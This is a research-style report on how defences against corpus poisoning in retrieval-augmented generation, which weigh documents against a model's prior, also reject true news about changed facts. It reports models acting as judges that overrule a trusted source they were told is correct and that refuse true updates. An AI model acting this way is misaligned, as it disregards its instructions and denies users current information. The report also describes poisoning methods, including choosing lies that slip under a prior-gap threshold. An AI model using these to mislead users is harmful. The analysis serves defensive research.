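# Post-cutoff events and fast-changing facts under prior-consistency checks in retrieval-augmented generation

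## What is a prior-consistency check, and which facts does it put at risk?

A large language model learns facts from its training text and stops learning when training ends. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way around this. A search step finds documents relevant to the user's question, and the model then answers with those documents in its prompt. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) lists Bing Chat, Perplexity, ChatGPT's search and Google's AI Overviews among the products that work this way.

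Corpus poisoning means planting false documents where the search will find them, so that the model gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. Some defences use a prior-consistency check, in which they compare each retrieved document with what the model learned in training and give the document less weight if the two disagree. This puts true reports of change at risk too, because a new officeholder or a new price also contradicts what the model learned. Getting such news is a large part of why people attach search engines to language models.

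### Why models need documents

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued that the knowledge an ordinary language model has memorised is hard to expand or revise. A RAG system keeps part of its knowledge outside the model, in a collection of texts that an operator can replace quickly.

They tested this on 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, using two collections built from copies of Wikipedia from those dates. They put questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" to the same model with each collection. With the 2016 texts it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 texts it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the texts and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% in one direction and 4% in the other. The system could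 update its answers without retraining largely because it followed the documents and had no step that penalised a text for disagreeing with the model.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, and how far behind the model is depends on that date. *Claude Fable 5.1*, an Anthropic documentation page, defines the "reliable" cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September with a reliable cutoff of June 2026. The gap at release was longer for the previous model, which has a January cutoff and a release date of 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. The gap also grows while a model stays in use. Anthropic has promised not to retire Claude Fable 5 before June 2027, when its knowledge will be about seventeen months old. Even the newest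 models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have a June 2026 cutoff, so by December they are about half a year behind.

A model is unlikely to know about an event after its training cutoff, but an earlier date is a much weaker sign that it does know. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked several models about dated news events without supplying any documents. Of 1,825 questions about events from before the cutoffs, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly and the open model DeepSeek-V3 answered 749. For events after the cutoffs, the six models they tested answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of questions correctly.

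### How corpus poisoning works

The standard attack comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which divides a RAG system into a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever turns the question and every text in the database into lists of numbers, scores each text's similarity to the question, and passes the few best matches to the model.

The attacker picks a target question and a target answer. The paper's running example is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", with the answer "Tim Cook". A planted text must meet two conditions. It must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to pick it, and it must lead the model to the target answer. These conditions can conflict, since a text that merely repeats the question would score very well in the search but would not produce the target answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text by joining two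 pieces, one for each condition.

The attacker needs very little access. In the harder of the two settings tested, the attacker can only add texts and cannot see the database, the retriever or the model. This is realistic for systems that draw on the open web, where an attacker can edit Wikipedia or put up a fake news site. An insider can also slip a file into a company's own collection. In results reported in 2024, planting five texts per question in a database of millions led the model to give the attacker's answer to 90% of the attacked questions. This attack success rate was 97% on one standard set of questions, where the database held 2,681,468 clean texts.

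Those figures come from old models, but researchers still test defences against this attack. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it as their main test in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. They plant five documents per question and use a retriever that returns five, so planted texts can fill every place. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. In that case, a defence that takes a vote among the documents will fail. The defender would therefore like a source of evidence that the attacker cannot alter, and what the model learned in training is an obvious candidate.

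### The check and its appeal

A prior-consistency check is any step that lowers trust in a retrieved document because the document contradicts the model's prior. The prior is the answer the model would give from training alone, without any documents. The check may discard the document or give it less weight, and it may be a separate program or a line in the model's instructions. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the model's internal knowledge to "rebut malicious documents" that survive an earlier filter.

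Without such a step, models give up right answers fairly easily. *ClashEval* (2024) tested what models do when a document and the prior disagree. When only the prior was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When only the document was right, both models kept their own wrong answer in about 4% of cases. These models wrongly followed the document more often than they wrongly kept their prior, so there was room to make them rely more on the prior.

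How far to push the check depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that 90% of documents are true, that the model knows the answer to 95% of the questions, and that their errors are independent. Among 1,000 questions with one document each, the model is right and the document wrong on 95, the document is right and the model wrong on 45, and both are wrong on five. So a document that contradicts the model is wrong about two times in three, even though 90% of documents are true. The case for the check rests entirely on this result, and it is a good case for well-known facts.

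If the model answers only half the questions correctly, the same calculation gives 50 questions where only the document is wrong and 450 where only the model is wrong. A document that contradicts the model is then right more than four times in five. Roughly speaking, a contradiction is a reason to favor the model over the document only where the model is right more often than the documents are. Attackers lower the documents' accuracy, while the passage of time lowers the model's.

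When a model's knowledge conflicts with ordinary web search results, each seems to be right about half the time. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 questions from four standard collections, including general, biomedical and obscure ones, and retrieved ten passages for each through Google Search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's knowledge conflicted with what the passages supported on 19.2% of the questions. The model was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the retrieved text in 52.6%, so always trusting the model would have been wrong slightly more often than right, even though no passages had been planted. The questions were not selected for recent changes, so these figures describe conflict in general and don't measure how much the check reduces accuracy on news.

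### What the check does to changed, new and unchanged facts

What the model has learned about the particular fact matters most, and averages like these obscure it. The model may have an old value, no value, or a value that is still right.

Apple announced on 20 April 2026 that John Ternus would succeed Tim Cook, chief executive since 2011, and the change took effect on 1 September, as reported in Xinhua's *John Ternus succeeds Tim Cook as Apple CEO* (2026). A model with a January 2026 cutoff was trained on some fifteen years of text in which Cook runs Apple, and on none about the April announcement. For that model, the name of Apple's chief executive is a changed fact, because the value it learned has since been replaced. A news story that names Ternus is a legitimate update, a true document that reports the new value. A prior-consistency check lowers trust in that story. If it lowers trust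 far enough, the system gives the user the stale answer "Tim Cook" even though it had retrieved the correct one.

The attack above, "Tim Cook runs OpenAI", and the legitimate update "John Ternus runs Apple" are the same sort of claim about the same sort of job, and each contradicts something the model learned. A check that looks only for contradiction cannot tell them apart. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) reports this problem with its own check, which holds back any claim that the original model confidently contradicts. The check separated lies about known facts fairly well from true claims about people the model had never heard of. It could hardly separate the same lies from legitimate updates, and it blocked many of those updates. The models in the experiment were learning claims permanently, not reading documents to answer a question, so the results only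 approximate how much a check like this would block legitimate updates in RAG.

The model's cutoff matters as much as the fact does. Claude Fable 5.1, with its June cutoff, may well have trained on reports of the April announcement. But Cook was still chief executive in June, and nearly everything written about Apple up to then described him that way. The model might answer with either name, and whether the check blocks the news depends on which name it gives.

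With a post-cutoff event, the model usually has no belief for a document to contradict. On 30 November 2026, 127 members of the Swedish parliament voted to give Ulf Kristersson another term as prime minister and 158 voted against, according to Xinhua's *Swedish parliament re-elects Kristersson as PM* (2026). He still won, because blocking him required 175 votes. A model with a June cutoff, asked how many members voted against him, has no earlier figure to compare with the document's. If it answers that it doesn't know, the check finds no conflict and accepts the document's figure, whether true or false.

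Lai and Huang's results show how complete that exposure can be. They gave models a passage that supported either the true answer or a planted false one, and told them to use both the passage and their own knowledge and, if the two conflicted, to give the answer they believed correct. This prompt is a mild prior-consistency check. On post-cutoff events, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer with 86.9% of the true passages and repeated the planted answer from 92.0% of the false ones, so it usually followed whichever passage it got. The experiment shows that the prompt gave little protection against false passages, but it didn't test whether a stronger check might reject true ones. A system that forces the model to answer first, whether or not it knows the answer, could do worse, because the check may then judge the document against a guess.

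The check works as intended when the model's value is still correct. Kristersson first took office in 2022 and is still prime minister after the vote, so a model that learned his name years ago has the right answer. If someone planted an article announcing that Magdalena Andersson had taken over, the lie would be plausible because her party won the most seats in September. But the article would contradict the model's prior, so the check would mark it down and the user would still get the correct answer.

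The pre-cutoff half of Lai and Huang's experiment is consistent with this. Its questions are about past events whose answers do not change, such as whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.1 repeated the planted answer on 42.7% of these questions, less than half its rate on recent events. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 80.5% on recent events to 33.9% on older ones, and the other three models tested on both sets showed smaller drops. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is loose, but knowing the answer does seem to help. Within the older set, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick repeated the planted answer on 92.8% of the questions it could not answer unaided, compared with 80.8% of the whole set.

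Any check of this kind has trouble telling Cook from Kristersson, because a model with a January cutoff has been trained on years of consistent text about both. The events that separate the two cases happened later, and the Swedish outcome stayed open for more than two months. Kristersson had resigned after the September election and was only a caretaker, and parliament voted down two other candidates before it came back to him. If it had accepted Andersson instead, the model's belief would have been the same, and the check would have rejected true reports that she was prime minister.

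## How do these defences compare a document with what the model believes?

A defence has to get the model to express its beliefs, because a program cannot look them up directly. In Astute RAG and TrustRAG, the model writes a short text from memory and then weighs it against the retrieved documents. SeCon-RAG skips the written text and has the model judge directly whether each document fits what it knows. In all three systems, the same model supplies the belief and does the judging, and none of the published prompts gives it today's date.

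### Astute RAG

Wang and colleagues designed Astute RAG to handle bad search results in general, including planted documents. In the first step, before the model sees any documents, it receives the question and an instruction to write an accurate and relevant passage that answers it, or "I don't know" if it is unsure. The method allows several passages, but the main experiments allowed at most one.

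The method then adds the passage from memory to the ten retrieved ones and labels each passage as memory or external. In the second prompt, the model groups passages that agree, keeps conflicting claims apart and drops anything irrelevant. It records which passages went into each group and whether they came from memory or from the search. It then proposes an answer for each group, scores its confidence in each answer by the "credibility and agreement" of the information, and returns the best-supported answer. The sorting can run several times, but by default it happens once, in the same prompt as the answer.

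The model's prior can decide the outcome in two places, because the passage it writes from memory supports one of the answers and the same model then scores all of them. Wang and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. It wrote from memory that it was Zachary Levi, and one retrieved passage agreed, but four others correctly named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, because its memory conflicted with the external sources. In the second, the model was asked who won the Oscar for best actor in the year of *Titanic*. Its memory and one retrieved passage both named Jack Nicholson, the other passages did not help, and the model gave Nicholson 100%.

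The first example is encouraging for legitimate updates, since four pages outweighed the model's wrong memory. The second is more worrying, because one old article plus the model's memory could look just as convincing for an officeholder who has since left. The article and the memory are hardly independent, since the model learned the name from articles of that kind, so the method in effect counts the same outdated information twice.

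Wang and colleagues also had a model grade the intermediate steps. It rated the grouping correct in 98.2% of cases and the confidence scores in 95.0%, so the model being graded mostly followed the procedure. But the grader checked only whether a score matched the support in the passages, so a high score for a well-supported but outdated answer would pass. The memory labels seem to matter little, since removing them lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro only from 59.2% to 58.6%.

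Astute RAG has no step that checks when a passage was written or whether the answer could have changed. The model could still use a date without being instructed to, if the passage contains one. But the system keeps only the paragraph of each web page that matches the search engine's snippet, so a publication date at the top of the page is probably lost.

### TrustRAG

Zhou and colleagues built TrustRAG specifically to defend against poisoning. The first of its two stages doesn't use the model's prior beliefs. It splits the retrieved documents into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrievers also compare. Attackers often generate all their texts for a question with the same model, which makes the texts nearly alike, so TrustRAG discards a group whose members are too similar. A second test measures shared wording to avoid discarding clean documents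 that were grouped with a planted one.

This stage can also remove true documents. In a test with no planted documents, using one of the three embedding models tested, it kept 85.0% of the documents for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 70.6% for MS MARCO, a set built from Bing queries. Reprints of a news agency story may be especially likely to be removed, because they are almost identical.

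The second stage consists of three prompts:

1. The model sees only the question. It writes what it knows in under 50 words, or "I don't know" if it is unsure.
2. The model sees this note together with the remaining documents and merges them. It must leave out documents that try to instruct the system, documents that give a specific answer without context, and documents that are irrelevant or in conflict. The most consistent documents get priority.
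3. The model sees the question, the merged text and its own note again, with a warning that the external information may not be trustworthy. It must judge how reliable that information is, and then give the best answer it can from this judgement and its own knowledge.

The warning covers only the retrieved documents. The model gets no warning that its own note may be out of date, and none of the three prompts includes a request for a document's date or mentions that the fact may have changed.

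The model's prior matters most when the first stage has nothing to find. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing the model's note, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B and questions from Natural Questions. With one planted document per question, the attack success rate rose from 9% with the note to 34% without it. With five, the rate rose only from 2% to 3%, largely because the first stage was already removing the near-copies. The note is therefore mainly a defence against a single false page. However, in the first hours after a change, a true report may also be a single page that contradicts the rest.

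### PayPal's chief executive in TrustRAG's second stage

The following example is an illustration, not a reported run. Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), a study of facts that changed after models' cutoffs, uses this change. The study excludes changes announced before February 2026, so the training data of a model with a January cutoff contains nothing about this one.

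Suppose a user asks that model who runs PayPal, and the search returns five pages. One reports that Lores took over on 1 March 2026, two older articles name Chriss, and two are about PayPal's fees. All five pass the first stage.

At the first prompt, the model writes that Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal. The option to write "I don't know" doesn't help here, because all the recent text in the training data agrees on Chriss, and being out of date doesn't make the model less certain.

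The second prompt is the first point at which the model can discard the true page. The model now has six texts, of which three name Chriss and one names Lores. It is instructed to exclude conflicting documents and favour the most consistent ones, and the Lores page conflicts with the other three. The old articles alone would have outnumbered it two to one, and the note makes it three to one. If the search had found only one old article, the note would have broken a tie in favour of Chriss.

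The model could also discard the page under the rule against specific answers without context. A news story that explains who left and why should pass. A line on PayPal's own leadership page that reads "Enrique Lores, President and CEO" is much closer to what the rule describes, though it is about the best source available. Even if the model keeps the page, it rewrites everything into one merged text at this step and may drop the date.

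The third prompt gives the model another chance to reject Lores. If his name is still in the merged text, the model sees it under a warning about untrustworthy information, next to a note from its own knowledge that names Chriss, and can prefer the note. If the page naming Lores has already been dropped, the merged text and the note both name Chriss. This looks like confirmation, but they agree partly because the note influenced what went into the merged text.

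A good model may well get this right. The words "took over on 1 March 2026" explain the conflict, since Chriss held the job before that date and Lores holds it now. The prompts allow this reasoning but don't call for it, so the model may not use it. A planted page could also contain the same words. Once four of the five pages name Lores, the second prompt favours him, and only the third could still lead the model to answer "Chriss". The risk is greatest just after a change, while most of the web still has the old name.

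### When the model's note reads "I don't know"

The same prompts work differently for a post-cutoff event, such as the Swedish vote on Ulf Kristersson. A model with a June cutoff should write "I don't know" when asked how many members voted against him. At the second prompt, it can then only compare the retrieved pages with one another, and at the third, the only candidate answer comes from the external information.

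All this assumes the model writes "I don't know". It might instead recall the 2022 vote that first made Kristersson prime minister and write down that figure. The true page would then contradict the note and have the same problems as the Lores page.

Figures from Astute RAG, whose first prompt is nearly the same, give a rough idea of how well models judge this. With a limit of one passage per question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 0.69, so it declined on about three questions in ten. Without any documents, it answered 54.5% of the questions correctly. If it wrote correct passages for no more questions than it answered correctly, at least a fifth of its passages were wrong. These were general questions, not ones about recent events, and the model may decline more often when a question mentions a date it has never read about.

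### SeCon-RAG

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SeCon-RAG* that earlier defences filter too coarsely and discard useful documents. In their system, a language model first reduces each document to its entities (names, places, data), its intent (the main claim in one sentence) and the relations between the entities. For the PayPal page, one relation would be that Lores became chief executive of PayPal.

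As described, the first stage compares documents only with other documents. It removes a document only if two filters both flag it. One filter flags documents that are too close to the centre of a cluster, much as TrustRAG does. The other compares a document's entities and relations with those of ten clean documents picked by hand for each set of questions.

In practice, the model's prior seems to affect the second filter as well. The filter's prompt has the model score how misleading a document is, from 0 to 10, and look for phrases that suggest a "departure from reality". In the appendix, Si and colleagues show a reference document about a French aeroplane that disappeared in 1927, and two documents about the song "Can't Help Falling in Love" to be scored. The true one says that Elvis Presley recorded it first, and it scores 2, with the comment that it is factually accurate. The other,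 about a recording by Frank Sinatra, scores 8 as a false claim. The aeroplane article doesn't say who recorded the song, so the model must have drawn on its own knowledge, perhaps helped by the gushing tone of the Sinatra text.

The second stage, conflict-aware filtering, uses the prior openly. The model puts three questions to each retrieved document:

- Does it fit the user's question?
- Is it consistent with the other retrieved documents?
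- Is it factually compatible with the model's internal knowledge, considering the key entities?

The model then labels the document as trustworthy, poisoned, conflicting or irrelevant, and only trustworthy documents count towards the answer. Si and colleagues give no rule for combining the three results. They say only that the answer comes from documents that do well on all three, so failing the knowledge test may be enough to exclude a document. The Lores page would fail that test, and if the other pages were old it would fail the consistency test too. The model uses its prior again when it writes the final answer, because the prompt has it weigh internal against external knowledge and again warns only about external knowledge.

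Their example of an attack is a document that names Harris as US president. A true report that Donald Trump is president would look just as incompatible with what a model trained only until mid-2024 believes. The same problem arises with Ternus at Apple.

In SeCon-RAG, the model never writes down its belief, so an operator cannot inspect it and the model has no step where it can write "I don't know". A document about a post-cutoff event should pass, because it can hardly be incompatible with knowledge the model lacks. This is a guess about how models would read the question, since the prompt doesn't cover the case.

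The second stage matters to the defence. In a test with Mistral 12B on HotpotQA questions, with five planted documents each, removing the second stage raised the attack success rate from 8% to 56%, while removing the first raised it only to 25%. Si and colleagues removed the whole second stage at once, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the knowledge test.

SeCon-RAG comes closer to handling time than the other two systems. In the aeroplane example, its extraction step listed "1927" as an entity and linked it to the disappearance, and it would presumably extract "1 March 2026" from the PayPal page in the same way. But no later step uses the date. The model never has to check whether a document is newer than its training data, or whether the holder of a job like chief executive can change.

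### Defences from 2026

Some recent methods still use the model's prior. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes one for commercial models whose providers hide the internal probabilities. The model answers once from the documents and once from memory, both in plain language, and the method uses the two answers as a diagnosis. For PayPal, the answer from the documents would be Lores and the answer from memory would be Chriss. It would be useful for an operator to learn that the answers conflict, but the operator still wouldn't know which name is current. The check by Metales and Grabenheinrich on what a model learns permanently also uses the prior.

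Other defences look only at the documents. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does not use the model's beliefs, and the language model is used only to write the answer. The system retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest by the similarity of their embeddings. Each group of three or more gets a score that rises with its relevance to the question, its size and how tightly it clusters, and the system deletes the highest-scoring group. This filter does not favour Chriss just because the model learned his name, but it can still reject a true update when several documents report it in similar words. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to clean search results, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Several newspapers rewriting the same announcement would produce much the same pattern.

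*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives each document to a separate copy of the model and lets the copies debate. The method has no step in which the model writes down its own belief, although each copy may draw on knowledge from its training during the debate. The debate is meant to separate different causes of conflict. For example, two birth years for Michael Jordan may both be right, because one belongs to the basketball player and the other to a professor, while a third may be false. The test questions cover ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant text, but have no category for answers that were once correct, which is the conflict between the old PayPal articles and the new one.

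*Socrates-RAG* (2026) treats the candidate answers as hypotheses, picks one unresolved premise they depend on, and searches again for a record that would settle it. For PayPal, that might be a company filing about Chriss's departure. Because the method gathers new evidence instead of only reweighing the first search's results, it doesn't have to rely on the model's belief to break a tie.

It isn't always obvious which group a defence belongs to. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that has the model answer the question once with all the documents and then again with each one left out, which takes six runs for five documents. It scores each document by how far the answer and the model's uncertainty shift when that document is missing. The filter doesn't prompt the model for its belief, but the scores can still depend on it. Suppose the Lores page is the only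 useful one of the five. With it, the model answers Lores, and without it, the model answers Chriss from memory. If the filter treats a large shift as suspicious, as the design suggests, the true page would get a high score because it changed the answer, and so would a lone planted page.

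## Can a model's prior tell a true update from a lie?

Lies and legitimate updates can both contradict a model's prior, but the strength of the contradiction might distinguish them. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested this by scoring how strongly each claim contradicts the prior and comparing the scores for lies with those for updates.

### The prior gap

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Take a prompt such as "The chief executive of Apple is" and a claimed answer of n tokens. The surprise of that answer is its mean negative log-likelihood per token:

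surprise = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives the first token after reading the prompt, p₂ the probability of the second token after the prompt and the first, and so on. The model also answers the prompt itself, taking the likeliest token at each step. The prior gap is the difference between the two:

gap = surprise of the claimed answer − surprise of the model's own answer

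The check holds back any claim with a gap of 6 or more. The logarithms are natural, so at a gap of 6 the claimed answer is about 400 times less likely per token than the model's own. For example, if the model gives its own one-word answer a probability of 80%, the check holds back any rival word with a probability below about 0.2%.

Metales and Grabenheinrich ran this on three small open models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and with 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They took some claims from a set of facts about 120 invented people, which no model could know, and lies about the same people. They took the rest from CounterFact, which pairs real facts with false alternatives, and kept the facts that the model ranked above the false alternative. They used some of the alternatives as lies and 100 others as legitimate updates, which they declared newly true in the experiment's world.

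They report how well the gap separates lies from true claims as an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true claim. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

### Lies and updates get the same scores

The gap separated lies about known facts from true facts about invented people fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.82 for the larger one and 0.78 for Llama. The AUC for separating the same kind of lie from legitimate updates was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.56. The check held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates.

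A different threshold wouldn't help, because the scores for true updates and lies overlap almost completely. Raising the threshold lets through more updates and about the same number of additional lies. A further test on newly generated claims gave the following rates at a gap of 6.

| Type of claim | Share the check held back, across the three models |
|---|---|
| True, about a known fact | 17–20% |
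| True, about an invented person | 27–33% |
| False, about an invented person | 29–34% |
| False, about a known fact | 71–81% |
| Legitimate update of a known fact | 67–84% |

The invented people are the closest match in this experiment to post-cutoff events, since the model learned nothing about them in training. The check held back about three in ten claims about them, whether true or false, so it delayed true news without making the accepted claims more reliable. Some of these rejections came from the wording of the prompts. For example, after "The profession of X is", the model gives "a" or "an" a high probability and a bare "nurse" a low one.

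The near-tie between lies and updates follows from the experiment's design. Both came from the same list of false alternatives, and each item was a lie or an update only because of the set the experimenters put it in. The model had no information that could distinguish them, so an AUC far from 0.5 would have pointed to a mistake. Still, the setup fairly represents the hardest real case, in which the training text contains no hint of the change. The experiment also measures how often the check rejects true updates, which the design didn't determine, since the check could have let most contradictions through.

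Metales and Grabenheinrich tested a much simpler signal, the model's confidence in the first token of its own answer, which doesn't depend on the claim. It separated lies about known facts from true facts about invented people about as well as the gap did, with AUCs of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. So most of the gap's success on that comparison comes from detecting whether the model knows something about the subject. The gap does add some information, because it passes most claims that agree with the model, but it doesn't help determine whether a claim that contradicts the model is true.

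One experiment measured how many true updates the models still learned from a stream of claims when the gap check was in use. Of the claims that were either new facts or lies, 30% were lies. A simulated judge that was right 90% of the time had to approve each claim. The smaller Qwen model learned 90% of the updates with the judge alone, but only 24% with the gap check added. The other two models fell from about 90% to 17% and 20%.

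The check blocked far fewer lies than true claims. In the runs where half the claims had a trusted source, the smaller Qwen model believed about 13 fewer of the 171 lies with the check, but it also learned 66 fewer of the 100 updates and about 84 fewer of the 400 new facts. The check looks much more useful when there is no judge. In an earlier test of that kind, it cut the share of known-fact lies the model believed from nearly all to 24%. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many lies and updates arrive, but a system that already has a decent filter seems to gain little.

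An attacker can also pass the check more easily than an honest source can. Someone with access to the model can calculate the gap for many possible lies and submit only those below 6. In the experiment, 23% of the lies about known facts had a gap below 6. A newspaper reporting who runs Apple can't choose among answers this way, because only one name is true.

### Judges that overrule a trusted source

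The simulated judge made mistakes at random, but a real model's prior affects its judgments. Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore replaced the simulated judge with two language models, Microsoft's phi4 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They told each model to act as a strict fact-checker and answer "True" or "False". When a trusted source existed, they put its sentence above the claim and stated in the instructions that such a source is correct.

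Even when given the source, phi4 accepted only 30% of the legitimate updates and Llama 3.2 accepted 40%. Both accepted far more of the true claims when the source was about an invented person, 99% for phi4 and 65% for Llama 3.2. So phi4, at least, could read the source and follow the instruction, but it usually failed to when the source contradicted its prior. Without a source, phi4 accepted 4% of the updates and Llama 3.2 accepted 1%, and neither accepted any true claims about invented people.

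Caution kept out most lies about known facts, with phi4 accepting 5.9% of them and Llama 4.0%. But the student model learned only 19% of the updates with phi4 as judge and 23% with Llama, and adding the gap check reduced these to 7% and 8%. The judge and the gap check reject updates for much the same reason, so neither compensates for the other's mistakes. In the same study, letting a trusted source overrule both filters restored many of the updates.

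This is a problem for defences that ask a model to assess a document, such as SeCon-RAG and TrustRAG, whose prompts warn the model only about outside text. A model that overrules a source it has been told is correct will probably also overrule one that comes with a warning. Using a separate judge model doesn't help if the judge learned the same outdated facts.

However, the updates were less plausible than most real news. Many CounterFact facts, such as a person's native language, hardly ever change, so there is some reason to reject a sentence that reports a new one. Real reports also tend to explain the change. The PayPal story gives the date Lores took over, while these judges saw only a single source sentence. Their rejections still broke the instructions, but the rejection rate may be higher than it would be for ordinary reports about a new chief executive.

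The students' knowledge was also unreliable. When Metales and Grabenheinrich let the model answer freely before any training, its answer matched the recorded one for only 21% of the facts it supposedly knew. The models also learned claims permanently, so the shares of updates learned depend partly on the training method. The gap scores depend on it much less because they come from the original model, before it has learned any of the claims. A RAG system could calculate the same score for a claim in a retrieved page, but the score wouldn't account for the page's date or explanation.

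### Larger models and retrieved evidence

In a closer match to RAG, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as fact-checkers in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's "Current events" page, choosing events after the models' cutoffs. Each model first judged the claims from memory. For the claims it wrongly called false, the researchers then showed it accurate evidence from the references on Wikipedia and asked again.

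In a separate test on older political and general claims, the model was given false evidence about claims it had classified correctly from memory. The table gives both error rates. The last column covers only claims for which the model had given the correct verdict every time.

| Model | Still rejected true news after seeing accurate evidence | Gave up a confident, correct verdict after seeing false evidence |
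|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 70% |

Phi-4's 75% is close to the 70% of sourced updates it rejected in Metales and Grabenheinrich's study, although the claims and prompts were different. The other models vary too much for a single figure to describe how a judge will handle news.

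Models that rejected more true news also weren't reliably better at resisting false evidence. Phi-4 and Gemini rejected about three quarters of the true news and still accepted false evidence about half the time, while DeepSeek-V3 did better than both on both measures. Llama's 3% rejection rate isn't as good as it looks, because every news claim in the test was true, so a model that approved anything with evidence attached would get a perfect score. Llama accepted false evidence 70% of the time, which suggests that it comes close to doing this.

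These figures only approximate the harm a prior-consistency check would do. The models judged the claims without any added defence, and most of the claims concern new events rather than changed facts. The rates also exclude every news claim that a model had accepted from memory.

Even so, these results suggest that a model asked about a post-cutoff event it has never heard of may say the event didn't happen, rather than offer no objection. Phi-4 gave the same wrong verdict every time on 95% of the news claims it had rejected, and GPT-4o mini on 86%. TrustRAG's first prompt, which allows "I don't know", should therefore do less harm here than one that demands a true-or-false verdict.

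Newer models look better on a related task. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had thirteen models grade answers against a supplied reference answer, as many AI benchmarks do, and then replaced the reference with a wrong name or term. The models only had to check whether the answer matched the reference, so their priors about the correct answer should not have affected the grade.

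With a random swap, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points, depending on the question set. It typically erred by marking an answer wrong even though it matched the reference exactly. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. A version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before it answers lost 7.2 points on Natural Questions, while the ordinary version lost 28.9. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and in some families they did worse.

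Lee and colleagues also tested whether the conflict caused the drop. The drop almost disappeared when they swapped in a reference that matched the grader's incorrect prior. Firmer instructions helped GPT-4o only partly, reducing its drop on Natural Questions from 37.3 points to 22.5.

Two of their results suggest that models may accept real updates more readily than random swaps. GPT-4o lost only 13.0 points on Natural Questions when the replacement was a plausible wrong answer, and a real successor is usually plausible. The drops were also smallest on questions about fast-changing facts, perhaps because models hold weaker beliefs about them. These results are less reassuring when one person has held a job for fifteen years, because nearly all the training text names that person.

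Recent models do seem less likely to repeat a false claim about a well-known subject, at least when they have already answered from memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a sentence that contradicted a fact, mostly about films, books and other works. When the sentence came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 repeated its false answer at least 97% of the time, however famous the subject. When the models answered from memory first and then saw the sentence, Claude repeated the false answer for 95% of the obscure subjects but only 72% of the well-known ones, and GPT-5.5 did so for 95% and 71%.

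Every sentence in that experiment was false, so the models were correct to resist them. But a bare sentence reporting a true update would have looked much the same, so the models would probably have resisted it too. If so, a defence that has the model answer first, as Astute RAG and TrustRAG do, makes the model least likely to accept updates to the best-known facts.

A larger model's prior might still contain hints that the small models lacked. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o mini, with an October 2023 cutoff, judged a claim about Everton's last game at Goodison Park in May 2025. Its prior included the club's plans to move to a new stadium and the usual end of the season, so it accepted the claim as plausible. They class this as a hallucination because the model's training data could not have included the date. For a prior-consistency check, however, the claim was a true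 report of change that fitted the prior.

A model may also have partly learned changes that happened shortly before its cutoff. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents cases in which a model gives the outdated answer by default but gives the newer one with the right prompt. The prior gap compares every claim with the default answer, so it would count the newer answer as a contradiction. But a partly learned name should be less surprising than a random one, so such an update might get a smaller gap than a typical lie. An attacker could seek the same advantage by naming someone who was already a likely successor.

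## How do news, officeholders, prices and records differ under the check?

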